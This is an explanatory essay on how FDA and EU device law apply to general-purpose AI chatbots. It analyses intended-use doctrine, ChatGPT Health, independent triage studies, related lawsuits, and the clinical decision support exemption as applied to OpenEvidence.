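# Regulatory pathways for general-purpose AI models used as medical devices

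## How medical device law decides what it covers

In law, a medical device is a product whose maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. The category includes bandages, pacemakers and MRI scanners, and it has long included software, such as a program that marks suspected bleeding on a brain scan. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which devices companies may sell. The European Union regulates devices under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and private organizations called notified bodies, which member states designate, check most devices before sale. The United Kingdom's regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency.

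General-purpose AI models, which FDA calls foundation models, can do many different tasks and were not built for any one in particular. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can discuss medicine because the text they were trained on contains so much of it. Regulators authorize devices for stated uses, but a general-purpose model usually has no stated medical use, even though it can attempt nearly any medical task.

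### What counts as a device

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device in US law. The definition opens with a long list of things, such as instruments, machines and implants, but whether an article qualifies depends mainly on its intended use. It must be intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. A further clause leaves products that work mainly by chemical action in the body to drug law.

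Article 2 of the MDR defines a medical device in much the same way. It explicitly includes software and lists slightly more medical purposes, including prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis and treatment. Again, a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for one of those purposes. Recital 19, part of the MDR's explanatory introduction, applies this rule to software, so a general-purpose program is not a medical device even when people use it in a hospital.

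Both definitions depend on what the company sells the product for, not on what the product can do. A kitchen thermometer could probably reveal a fever, but it isn't a medical device, because the company sells it for cooking.

In 2016 Congress also excluded some software from the US definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. The exclusions also cover some clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. Other products are devices, but FDA chooses not to enforce its device requirements for them because they pose little risk. The agency calls this enforcement discretion. Its 2024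 briefing paper for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, gives the example of tools that generate health reminders for people with chronic diseases.

FDA applies the same logic to generative AI (GenAI). In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices," as quoted in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by the consultancy Innolitics. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA did not explain which generative AI functions are devices. The discussion paper is also not policy, and FDA's notice about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance.

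### How regulators establish what a maker intends

US law defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. The definition is in section 801.4 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the current text appears in *Meaning of intended uses* on eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. FDA and the courts infer this intent from what the company says, how it designed the product, and the circumstances in which it sells it. A disclaimer does not help the company much if the rest of the evidence contradicts it.

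When FDA amended its intended-use regulation in 2021, some commenters wanted only promotional claims to count as evidence of intended use. FDA refused in the preamble (Federal Register, 2021), citing decades of cases. In one, a shop had sold synthetic marijuana in packets marked "not for human consumption", and a jury still convicted the defendants of distributing misbranded drugs. In another, a maker of latex gloves denied any medical purpose, but the court held that the gloves were devices because the only customer bought them solely for medical use. Design also counts, as when a company sizes a stent for a use other than the one it claims. A product's name can be evidence too, as in FDA's hypothetical example of a product called "CardioCalm".

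The claims-only view has some merit because it would give companies a clear line. In a 2000 case about FDA's power over tobacco, the Supreme Court majority left open whether the view was correct. Four dissenting justices observed that the Act uses the word "intended", not "claimed". FDA followed the dissenters' reading before the case and has continued to do so.

The 2021 amendment limited how far FDA can rely on a maker's knowledge of unapproved uses. Companies had long worried that merely learning of such a use might oblige them to supply labelling for it. The final rule omits the wording behind that worry, as LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, explains. It also says FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device that way. Commenters asked FDA to delete "solely", but FDA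 kept it, so knowledge can still count together with other evidence.

This proviso protects only devices that FDA has already authorized or exempted from premarket notification, and it covers their use by health care providers, not by patients. A footnote in the preamble also excludes any product that has no lawful medical use on the market yet. A general chatbot that has not been authorized for any medical use does not qualify, and most of its users are not health care providers. Its developer surely knows that people ask it about their symptoms, but cannot rely on the proviso.

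The regulation leaves open whether a firm's knowledge alone can turn the chatbot into a device. Another part of section 801.4 allows evidence that people use an article, with the firm's knowledge, for a purpose the firm never advertised, and the exception does not limit that part for unauthorized products. One could argue that a model developer (the company that trains and supplies the model) has designed the model for medicine once it trains it on clinical conversations and publishes its scores on medical exams. The developer could answer that people will ask medical questions anyway and that it is making the answers safer. FDA's preamble gives that answer some support by analogy, because FDA does not treat a firm's safety warnings to health care providers about an unapproved use as evidence of intent. The regulation sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough to decide between the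 two arguments. FDA says that a single piece of evidence may settle one case, while several pieces together may settle another.

EU law depends more on the purpose the manufacturer states. The leading case is *Brain Products* (C-219/11), which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2012. BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. A competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop the sales because ActiveTwo did not carry the CE mark that a medical device needs. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The Court held that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. It based this partly on the rules for software. EU legislators had already made clear that use in a medical setting is not enough to make a program a medical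 device, and the Court saw no reason to treat other products differently.

That case arose under a directive that the MDR has since replaced, but the MDR still ties a product's status to the manufacturer's intention. It defines "intended purpose" by what the manufacturer puts in its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. That list does not include the product's design or the manufacturer's knowledge, so on paper a developer that does not mention medicine is less likely to face device regulation in the EU than in the United States. British device law, which still builds on the older directive, also starts from the manufacturer's intention, as *Brain Products* did.

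### Risk classes and routes to market

Once a product is a device, its intended use also determines how much proof its maker must provide. FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers in every class must meet general controls, which include registering with the agency and reporting injuries, unless FDA exempts them. For Class II, FDA can add special controls written for one type of device, such as a requirement to monitor its performance after sale. The EU has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and a rule for software puts most programs for diagnosis or treatment in IIa or above. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, a legal review for brain tumour specialists, found that almost all commercial AI devices in European radiology are in those classes (Agkatsev, Templeton and colleagues, 2026).

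| Route | Which devices take it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption (US) | Most of Class I | Compliance with general controls; FDA does not review the device before sale |
| 510(k) clearance (US) | Low to moderate risk, where a predicate exists: a similar device already legally on sale | Substantial equivalence to the predicate in intended use and technology, with performance tests |
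| De Novo (US) | Low to moderate risk, no predicate | Safety and effectiveness on the device's own evidence, and controls that can manage its risks |
| Premarket approval (US) | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence |
| Self-declaration (EU) | Most of Class I | A technical file and clinical evaluation, which the maker assesses itself |
| Notified body (EU) | Classes IIa, IIb and III | Technical documentation, a quality system and clinical evaluation, which the notified body examines; for Class III, normally clinical studies as well |

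At the end of either EU route the maker puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it across the Union.

Most devices that FDA reviews before sale go through the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its device has the same intended use as an existing device, called the predicate, and that any difference in technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. It doesn't have to prove independently that the device helps patients. If the comparison fails, the maker can turn to De Novo, and a device that succeeds there can serve as a predicate for later ones. In its 2024 briefing paper, FDA thought a generative AI product would likely raise different questions from an older, non-generative one with exactly the same intended use, because the generative product's behaviour is less certain. That would rule out the older product as a predicate.

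FDA authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices between 1995 and June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Most are in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most also came through 510(k), though CRS gives no percentage. CRS thought none of them was generative, but that appears to be slightly out of date. Innolitics reports that UpDoc received 510(k) clearance in December 2025 for a narrow, clinician-supervised product built on a language model. Nearly all of FDA's experience with AI is still with non-generative software, such as programs that outline an organ on a scan or estimate a patient's risk of one event.

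### One model, three uses

A clinic's office might ask a general-purpose model to draft a letter to an insurer. A patient might paste in blood test results and ask what they mean. Another patient, who has diabetes, might type in a week of glucose readings and ask how much insulin to take that night. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds, are the same for all three requests.

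The letter falls outside device law. In the US it counts as administrative support, and FDA's 2024 paper gives insurance pre-authorization as an example. In the EU it serves none of the purposes listed in Article 2. However, FDA notes that a model sold for administrative work can produce medical output. For example, a tool for summarizing a doctor's conversation with a patient might invent a diagnosis that was never discussed. FDA treats this as a problem of knowing where the intended use ends, and wants makers to control it by design.

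An AI model's answer to a patient's question about a blood test can be general information or a diagnosis. Suppose the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over roughly three months, is 8.1 percent. An answer that explains what HbA1c is resembles a textbook page. An answer that tells the patient the figure means diabetes is a diagnosis from the patient's own data, and FDA counts software intended to give patients that kind of answer among the devices it means to oversee. A single follow-up question can lead from the first answer to the second. Whether the law applies still depends on what the company offered the product for, which can't be determined from the answer alone.

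With insulin, the model's output is clearly a treatment recommendation for one person. If a company builds an app on the model and advertises it as an insulin adviser, the app is a device, and the company needs authorization before selling it. The device maker is that company, not the model developer, which supplied the weights and made no medical claim. Section 801.4 has a similar rule, under which a seller that intends a product for different uses from those its supplier intended must label it for the new ones. Under FDA's long-standing guidance on off-the-shelf software, a manufacturer that uses such a component gives up control over it but remains responsible for the safety of the finished device.

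If the patient instead gives the same readings to a general chatbot, the model may well propose the same dose. But no one had to apply to FDA first, because no one had offered the chatbot for dosing insulin. Device law covers the chatbot only if the evidence shows that its developer intended such a use, and much of that evidence (advertisements, design choices, knowledge of what users do) may accumulate after release. Section 801.4 allows for this, since a product's intended uses may change once it is on the market. But review before sale is the strongest tool in device law, and here the requirement for it arises late or not at all.

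As FDA explained in the 2021 preamble, a company can ship ordinary software with a function locked, and the agency may leave that function out of its review. The company needs authorization before unlocking it. I see no clean equivalent in a general-purpose model. Its ability to suggest an insulin dose is spread through the same weights it uses to write a letter, so the developer can't lock it separately. A developer can train the model to refuse such requests, but refusals are a matter of degree, and users get around them.

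### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Authorization depends on tests, and the usual tests suit software that takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer. For example, to test a program that reads head scans and reports whether there is bleeding, its maker collects scans representative of the patients and scanners it will be used with, has radiologists establish the right answer for each, and counts the errors. If the program makes no mistakes on 300 independent cases, the maker can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent.

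In a 2026 paper, FDA concedes that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, because the range of inputs and outputs may be too large to sample (quoted in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Size can't be the whole explanation, because the number of possible head scans, counted pixel by pixel, is also astronomically large. A set of 300 scans can still be informative because the maker can describe the population they come from and draw a fair sample of it.

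That description is not available for open-ended text. Patients ask about anything, in any words, and FDA notes that a small change in phrasing can change the response. The same question can also get different answers at different times. Conversations are even harder to sample because each message depends on the last reply. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes FDA's concern that an exchange may begin by informing a patient and end by directing what the patient does, a shift that a test of single questions would miss.

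A general-purpose model's replies are also harder to score than readings of a scan. A scan either shows bleeding or it doesn't, but a good reply to a worried patient can take many forms, and a reply can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the advice to go to hospital. Even a correct answer can count as an error if it falls outside the use the maker tested, as when a product meant for explaining blood tests gives sound advice on insulin.

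Makers can recover much of the old method by narrowing the product. FDA suggests controlling inputs and outputs, and confining models to one topic, so that existing performance measures still apply. An insulin product that accepts only glucose readings and returns a dose within a fixed range can be tested in much the same way as the head-scan program. Narrowing the product gives up generality that made the model attractive. For products that keep more of it, FDA raises the possibility, in its 2026 paper, of an evaluation loosely modelled on how doctors qualify.

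## ChatGPT Health: a general chatbot that answers patients' medical questions

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets its general chatbot read a person's medical records and answer whatever the person asks. This broad scope makes it harder to test than a narrow product.

In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI said people could connect hospital records and apps such as Apple Health or MyFitnessPal, then ask about recent test results, prepare for an appointment, or get advice on diet and exercise. By the company's count, more than 230 million people were already asking ChatGPT health questions every week. OpenAI also wrote that Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and most of the legal argument about the product depends on that sentence.

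Health used the same model as ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI says more than 260 physicians helped shape the model over two years by commenting on its answers, including on how urgently it should tell someone to see a clinician. What Health added was a link to personal data. OpenAI first kept that data in a separate space within the app, which it opened to a small group of testers. But more than 70 percent of the testers' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). So when it opened the feature to US adults on 23 July, it let ChatGPT use the connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission.

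The disclaimer was still there by the autumn, but ChatGPT could also raise health matters unasked, for example when it detected a new trend in someone's Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*.

### No US exemption clearly covers it

The disclaimer explains how OpenAI could launch without asking FDA first. But FDA judges intended use from all the evidence, and the disclaimer leaves out some of the statute's medical purposes, such as prevention. Some of OpenAI's own statements also come close to describing diagnosis. Helping someone follow a cholesterol trend is arguably education, but teaching a model how urgently to send people to a clinician is teaching it triage, which requires some view of what might be wrong.

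OpenAI could try to rely on the rules for wellness products. Congress excluded healthy-lifestyle software from device regulation, and FDA also leaves alone other low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness, which includes fitness, sleep, stress and weight. FDA revised this policy, *General Wellness* (2026), on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI's launch. A maker may mention a disease only where doctors widely accept that healthy habits help, as with an app that encourages exercise to reduce the risk of high blood pressure.

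A chatbot looks low-risk under this test, perhaps lower-risk than it is. FDA asks whether the product is invasive, whether it is an implant, and whether its technology could hurt someone without specific controls. The agency's examples include sunlamps, lasers and needles, but none involves harm from bad advice.

The intended-use requirement is harder for OpenAI to meet. The policy applies only if every intended use is a wellness use. Advice about sleep or workouts qualifies, but comparing a new lab result with earlier ones, or summarizing what has changed since a hospital visit, is hard to describe as lifestyle coaching.

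The January revision mainly helped makers of wearables by allowing some non-invasive sensors to estimate measures such as blood pressure for wellness purposes. FDA also explained what a wellness product may tell its user when a reading looks unusual. At an FDA town hall on the revision, an official gave the sample message "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days", followed by a suggestion to check with a doctor. The message must not name a condition such as tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat) or give the clinical threshold of 100 beats per minute. ChatGPT's unprompted updates about Apple Health trends closely resemble these notifications. A chatbot that then explained what the trend might mean would quickly exceed what FDA allows.

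FDA has acted against a product near this line before, sending a warning letter in July 2025 to WHOOP, which makes a fitness wearable, about its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature. Chen (2026), in a guide for device companies, describes the January revision as partly a response to the confusion the letter caused.

The exclusion for clinical decision support doesn't help OpenAI either. One of its four conditions is that the software supports a health care professional. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that software for patients and caregivers stays under the agency's other device policies. OpenAI sells a separate product called ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the same explanation of a lab result might be subject to device law when a patient reads it but not when a doctor does. The rules differ because a doctor can check the basis for a recommendation and most patients can't.

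FDA has long chosen not to enforce device rules against simple symptom checkers. These include software that takes a checklist of common symptoms and returns possible conditions, with advice on when to see a doctor, and software that uses a questionnaire to recommend a type of medical facility. ChatGPT can do both, and I think this is the best argument that FDA's restraint is consistent with its past practice. The argument's weakness is that a reviewer can check a questionnaire branch by branch but can't check a chatbot that way.

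FDA's leaders have shown little interest in regulating general chatbots. In January 2026 Commissioner Marty Makary said of products that simply provide information, "like ChatGPT or Google", that "we're not going to outrun that lion", as MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* reported. He added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns. In September the trade publication MedTech Dive described commercial chatbots as outside FDA's purview and quoted a medical ethicist and a patient advocate who worried about that. MedTech Dive's description is accurate about FDA's practice, but the law is less settled because no exclusion plainly covers all of ChatGPT Health. The product has stayed out of review because of its disclaimer and because FDA has not challenged it.

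### Why Europeans could not join

OpenAI excluded people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the early testing and gave no reason in its launch post. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026), in *Emerging shadow health systems*, read the exclusion as a sign that the company expected trouble with regulators. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *Health Care Without the Hospital*, links it to the EU's AI Act, which places heavy obligations on high-risk systems, including some in health care.

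Device law is an awkward explanation, though, because van Kolfschooten and Petročnik also argue that a disclaimer can keep such a product outside the MDR. The regulation applies according to the manufacturer's stated purpose, so two tools that do the same job can face different duties depending on how their makers describe them. Software outside the MDR also avoids the high-risk duties that the AI Act attaches to medical devices. It is then mostly subject to the Act's rules for general-purpose models and a duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, neither of which requires evidence that the medical advice is good.

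If they are right, the disclaimer would have kept ChatGPT Health outside the MDR, and data protection law looks like at least as good an explanation. The EU gives health data special protection and requires an impact assessment before large-scale processing of it. Alternatively, OpenAI's lawyers may have been less sure about the disclaimer, since a strict authority could find a medical purpose in the company's promotional offer to help people understand test results. ChatGPT Health offers some general health information and some help with decisions about diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, think a patient-facing model is probably a device if its maker intends it to inform such decisions, while one that offers general health information may not be.

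Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik worry more about the effects of millions of people consulting a chatbot first than about individual wrong answers. They call the result a "shadow health system", private infrastructure that does part of the work of health care without its safeguards. Overly alarming answers fill clinics with people who don't need care, while overly reassuring ones lead sick people to arrive late. People with a good doctor can use the chatbot to prepare for a visit, but people without one may use it as a replacement and have nobody to catch its mistakes.

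Their main remedy is to presume that software has a medical purpose if it processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalized guidance, unless its maker shows otherwise. They also suggest that the EU could add such products to the MDR's list of regulated products without a medical purpose, or to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

The strongest reply is that people would look for medical answers online anyway. Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president for health products, told reporters in July that hundreds of millions of people already do so and that many can't get good care quickly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Europeans can still type their symptoms into ordinary ChatGPT, so keeping Health out of Europe only means that the chatbot answers without their records.

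Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik accept that these tools lower barriers to health information, and they don't want to ban them. They also say that researchers still need to measure the real-world effects, so the shadow system is for now a plausible hypothesis. The reply reveals a practical problem with their presumption. The presumption would apply to a chatbot that reads clinical records, but testers had most of their health conversations outside the space that OpenAI had built for such conversations. A rule that applies only when someone connects a record could leave the larger group of users as they are now, with a chatbot that has less information about them.

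### What independent tests found

Within days of the launch, a team based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York tested the product's triage advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), describes 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as lab values and vital signs. The team varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as an insurance problem. They collected 960 responses, one for each of 16 variants of the 60 versions.

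ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians decided which level was right, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer:

| Right answer | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
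| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The emergency cases attracted the most concern. In 33 of 64 responses to them, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department.

That 52 percent comes from only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the model listed the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The study also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets lowers the rate to 33 of 192, or 17 percent. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in real life, because that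 depends on which emergencies people bring to it. The test does show a specific weakness in cases where the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

ChatGPT Health responded inconsistently to suicide risk. In one test, a 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no lab results, but in none when the researchers added normal lab results.

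The study also partly supports Alexander's case for connected records. Adding lab values and other findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent, mostly because ChatGPT Health stopped sending people with minor complaints to a doctor. Under-triage of emergencies rose from 46.9 to 56.2 percent, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The researchers typed the findings into the prompt, so they did not test the record connection. They also made the chatbot choose one of four levels, whereas in a real conversation it might have given advice like "go now if it gets worse". They tested a small model, GPT-5 mini, at a single point in time.

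OpenAI says its newer models do far better. Alexander told reporters in July that the latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care in more than 99 percent of cases that need it and avoid unnecessary escalation 99 percent of the time. Those figures come from the company's own evaluations, so they depend on the cases it chose.

A more recent independent test found more under-triage than OpenAI did, though much less than the January study. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) scored 150 responses on respiratory problems from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7 percent, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3 percent and xAI's Grok 4.1 13.3 percent. Among the 50 high-risk responses, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four. That would be very unlikely if the true rate were 1 percent, so the test's cases were probably harder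 than OpenAI's, or its standard stricter. The test used the general models without anyone's records attached.

Ramaswamy and colleagues think consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do. The maker of an authorized triage device would have had to produce this kind of evidence before anyone used it, and to report injuries afterwards. Outsiders tested ChatGPT Health only after its release, and OpenAI keeps replacing the models.

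### What a disclaimer is worth

Martin and Peile, writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, think the disclaimer matters very little. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT what is wrong with them, and FDA may consider that knowledge alongside other evidence. They also argue that if OpenAI could stop people from using the product for diagnosis and doesn't, that design choice is evidence of intent.

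A company's knowledge that people use its product for medical questions can't be enough on its own to require FDA regulation, because FDA would then also have to regulate Google and every publisher of a home medical guide. Makary's remark about the lion fairly describes what would happen.

The design argument has a different problem, which is that it could discourage behaviour we want. A chatbot that recognizes a possible stroke and tells the person to call an ambulance is doing triage. If FDA treated that as proof of medical intent, a cautious developer would have a reason to remove it. A chatbot that refused every medical question would be in a stronger legal position but much more dangerous for someone having a stroke.

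Still, OpenAI has actively supported medical use by building a connection to hospital records, inviting people to ask about their lab results, and having physicians grade the answers. Epstein Becker Green contrasts these chatbots with WebMD, which showed every reader the same human-written articles, while the chatbots give personal answers in conversation and sometimes invent things. So I'd give the disclaimer real weight for ordinary ChatGPT and much less for Health. OpenAI made that distinction harder to apply in July, when it made the connected records available in every conversation.

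The disclaimer also matters outside device law. Epstein Becker Green notes that OpenAI's terms leave users to judge the answers for themselves, with little legal recourse if the advice is wrong. Several plaintiffs are now testing that in court. Quartz (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges ChatGPT told him to rest at home and that his symptoms would need a doctor only after eight to ten more episodes. He then had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. His 2025 conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, according to MobileSyrup. Alexander responded that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions.

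Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that a family accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence by recommending drug doses. Florida sued in June over OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is safe, citing dangerous medical advice among other harms, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

These plaintiffs rely on product liability and consumer protection law, which don't require a court to decide whether ChatGPT is a medical device. But Winters has asked the court to shut down ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe, which would be close to premarket review.

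## OpenEvidence and the US exemption for clinical decision support

OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions, has a much better claim to the exemption for clinical decision support than ChatGPT Health, which isn't covered because patients use it. A doctor types a question in ordinary language and gets an answer with citations to medical research. Sacra's *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM*, a profile for investors, gives the example of asking which antibiotic is best for a pneumonia patient who has cerebral palsy and breathes through a tube in the windpipe. The service is free to doctors, and drug and device companies pay to advertise on it.

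OpenEvidence says verified US health professionals used it for about 18 million consultations in December 2025, up from about 3 million a month a year earlier. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, attributes the growth to partnerships with sources that doctors already trust, such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* (MedCity News, 2026). By May 2026 the company counted 30 million questions a month, and more than half of US physicians were regular users, according to a *New York Times* article that Currier (2026) excerpts. The company also claims that over 40 percent of US physicians use the product daily, but DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* points out that no published method explains this figure.

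If OpenEvidence can lawfully operate without FDA authorization, the most likely reason is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

### The four conditions

The section excludes a software function from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

1. **Signals.** The function does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor or a laboratory instrument.
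2. **Information.** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as studies and guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** It supports a health care professional, or gives the professional recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. **Review.** It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

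The conditions apply to each function separately, so one app can contain both exempt functions and device functions. They also concern what the software is intended to do, so evidence of the maker's intent matters here too.

### An antibiotic for a patient with kidney failure

Suppose a doctor tells the chatbot that a 70-year-old on dialysis has pneumonia. The doctor types in the symptoms, the blood results and the radiologist's written report on the chest X-ray, then asks which antibiotic to prescribe and at what dose. The kidneys clear many antibiotics, so a normal dose can build up when they fail.

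The query meets the signals condition because the FDA treats a lab result or a radiologist's report as medical information. If the doctor instead uploaded the X-ray and asked the chatbot to read it, that function would be a device because it would analyse a medical image. Even an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

The information condition is also easy to meet if the answer comes from guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and drug labels. A general chatbot that relies on its web training data would have more trouble. FDA's examples of devices include software that suggests a diagnosis using information not traceable to well-understood and accepted sources.

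The safest way to meet the recommendations condition is to give a list of suitable antibiotics, which the software may rank. If the software names a single drug, FDA considers that a specific treatment output, and the function fails the condition. However, since January 2026 FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

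That example is odd, since doctors treating an infection can often choose among several reasonable drugs. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". A chatbot that named one drug when three were appropriate might qualify for neither the exemption nor the leniency. A chatbot may also list options in one answer and name a single drug in the next, whereas FDA assumes in most of its examples that the maker has fixed the form of the output. FDA's closest example is a diagnostic tool that usually offers several possibilities but may offer one when the others are highly improbable.

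FDA illustrates the review condition with software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The software shows the doctor who it is for, which patient data it used, which guidelines it follows, how the patient matches their criteria, and whether any expected data were missing. For the pneumonia patient, a good answer would need more than a drug name and dose. It would cite the guideline and the drug's label, show where the dialysis dose comes from, and note that the doctor hasn't mentioned allergies. OpenEvidence answers with citations, which suits this well.

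### A suspected stroke

An emergency doctor might type that a patient's right arm went weak 90 minutes ago and that the radiologist saw no bleeding on the head scan, then ask whether to give a clot-dissolving drug. The function that answers this question is almost certainly a device, even though the input is still text and the user is still a doctor.

FDA's examples of devices include a very similar function, software that uses a radiologist's score from a suspected stroke patient's head scan to advise whether to start a specific drug. It fails the recommendations condition because it gives a specific treatment output. It fails the review condition because the decision is urgent, and FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice. The leniency for single recommendations doesn't apply, because it requires the function to meet every other condition.

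Some uses in acute care can meet the review condition. At a town hall in March 2026, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that a tool predicting a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours fails the condition, but that other software warning of harm within 24 hours might not, according to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Use in intensive care doesn't settle the question either, and makers have to judge how much time the doctor will have in practice.

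This is hard to handle in a chatbot, because the doctor types both questions into the same box. The company could tell users not to rely on it in emergencies, or try to detect urgent questions and decline to answer them. If the company only added a warning, FDA would have to weigh it against the rest of the evidence, as it would with OpenAI's disclaimer.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA published its first final guidance on these conditions in September 2022. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, said the agency had added requirements not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They had a point, since Congress mentioned neither urgency nor the number of options.

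The agency replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026, the same day it revised its wellness policy. It did so without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. A corrected version followed on 29 January, which removed two leftover references to time-critical decisions. The main differences from the text of FDA (2022) are these:

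| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails the recommendations condition | Still fails, but FDA does not enforce if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other conditions |
| A risk score for a disease | Fails the recommendations condition | Gets the same leniency where a single score is clinically appropriate |
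| Time-critical decisions | Fail both the recommendations and review conditions | Fail the review condition only |
| Repeated measurements | Count as a pattern, so the function fails the signals condition | Same, but occasional readings such as routine vital signs generally do not count |
| Explaining the software | Plain-language account of inputs, the algorithm's logic or methods, datasets and validation | Summary of the general approach, data and validation, in detail suited to the user, with background on the underlying sources |

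The change on single recommendations matters most. In 2022 FDA worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, and thought a doctor would accept one answer more readily than a list. The 2026 guidance still discusses automation bias but omits that argument. One sensible reason to relax the rule is that a maker shouldn't have to pad the list with worse drugs when only one is safe for a patient.

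FDA did this indirectly, by keeping the rule that a specific recommendation fails the condition but announcing that it would not always enforce the consequences. Gonzalez and Newberger find the result a bit confusing. The policy also gives makers less security than the exemption does, because the function legally remains a device and a later FDA could withdraw the policy without a new law. FDA has changed its mind on this before. It proposed enforcement discretion in a 2019 draft but left it out of the 2022 guidance, according to the slides for FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* (2022).

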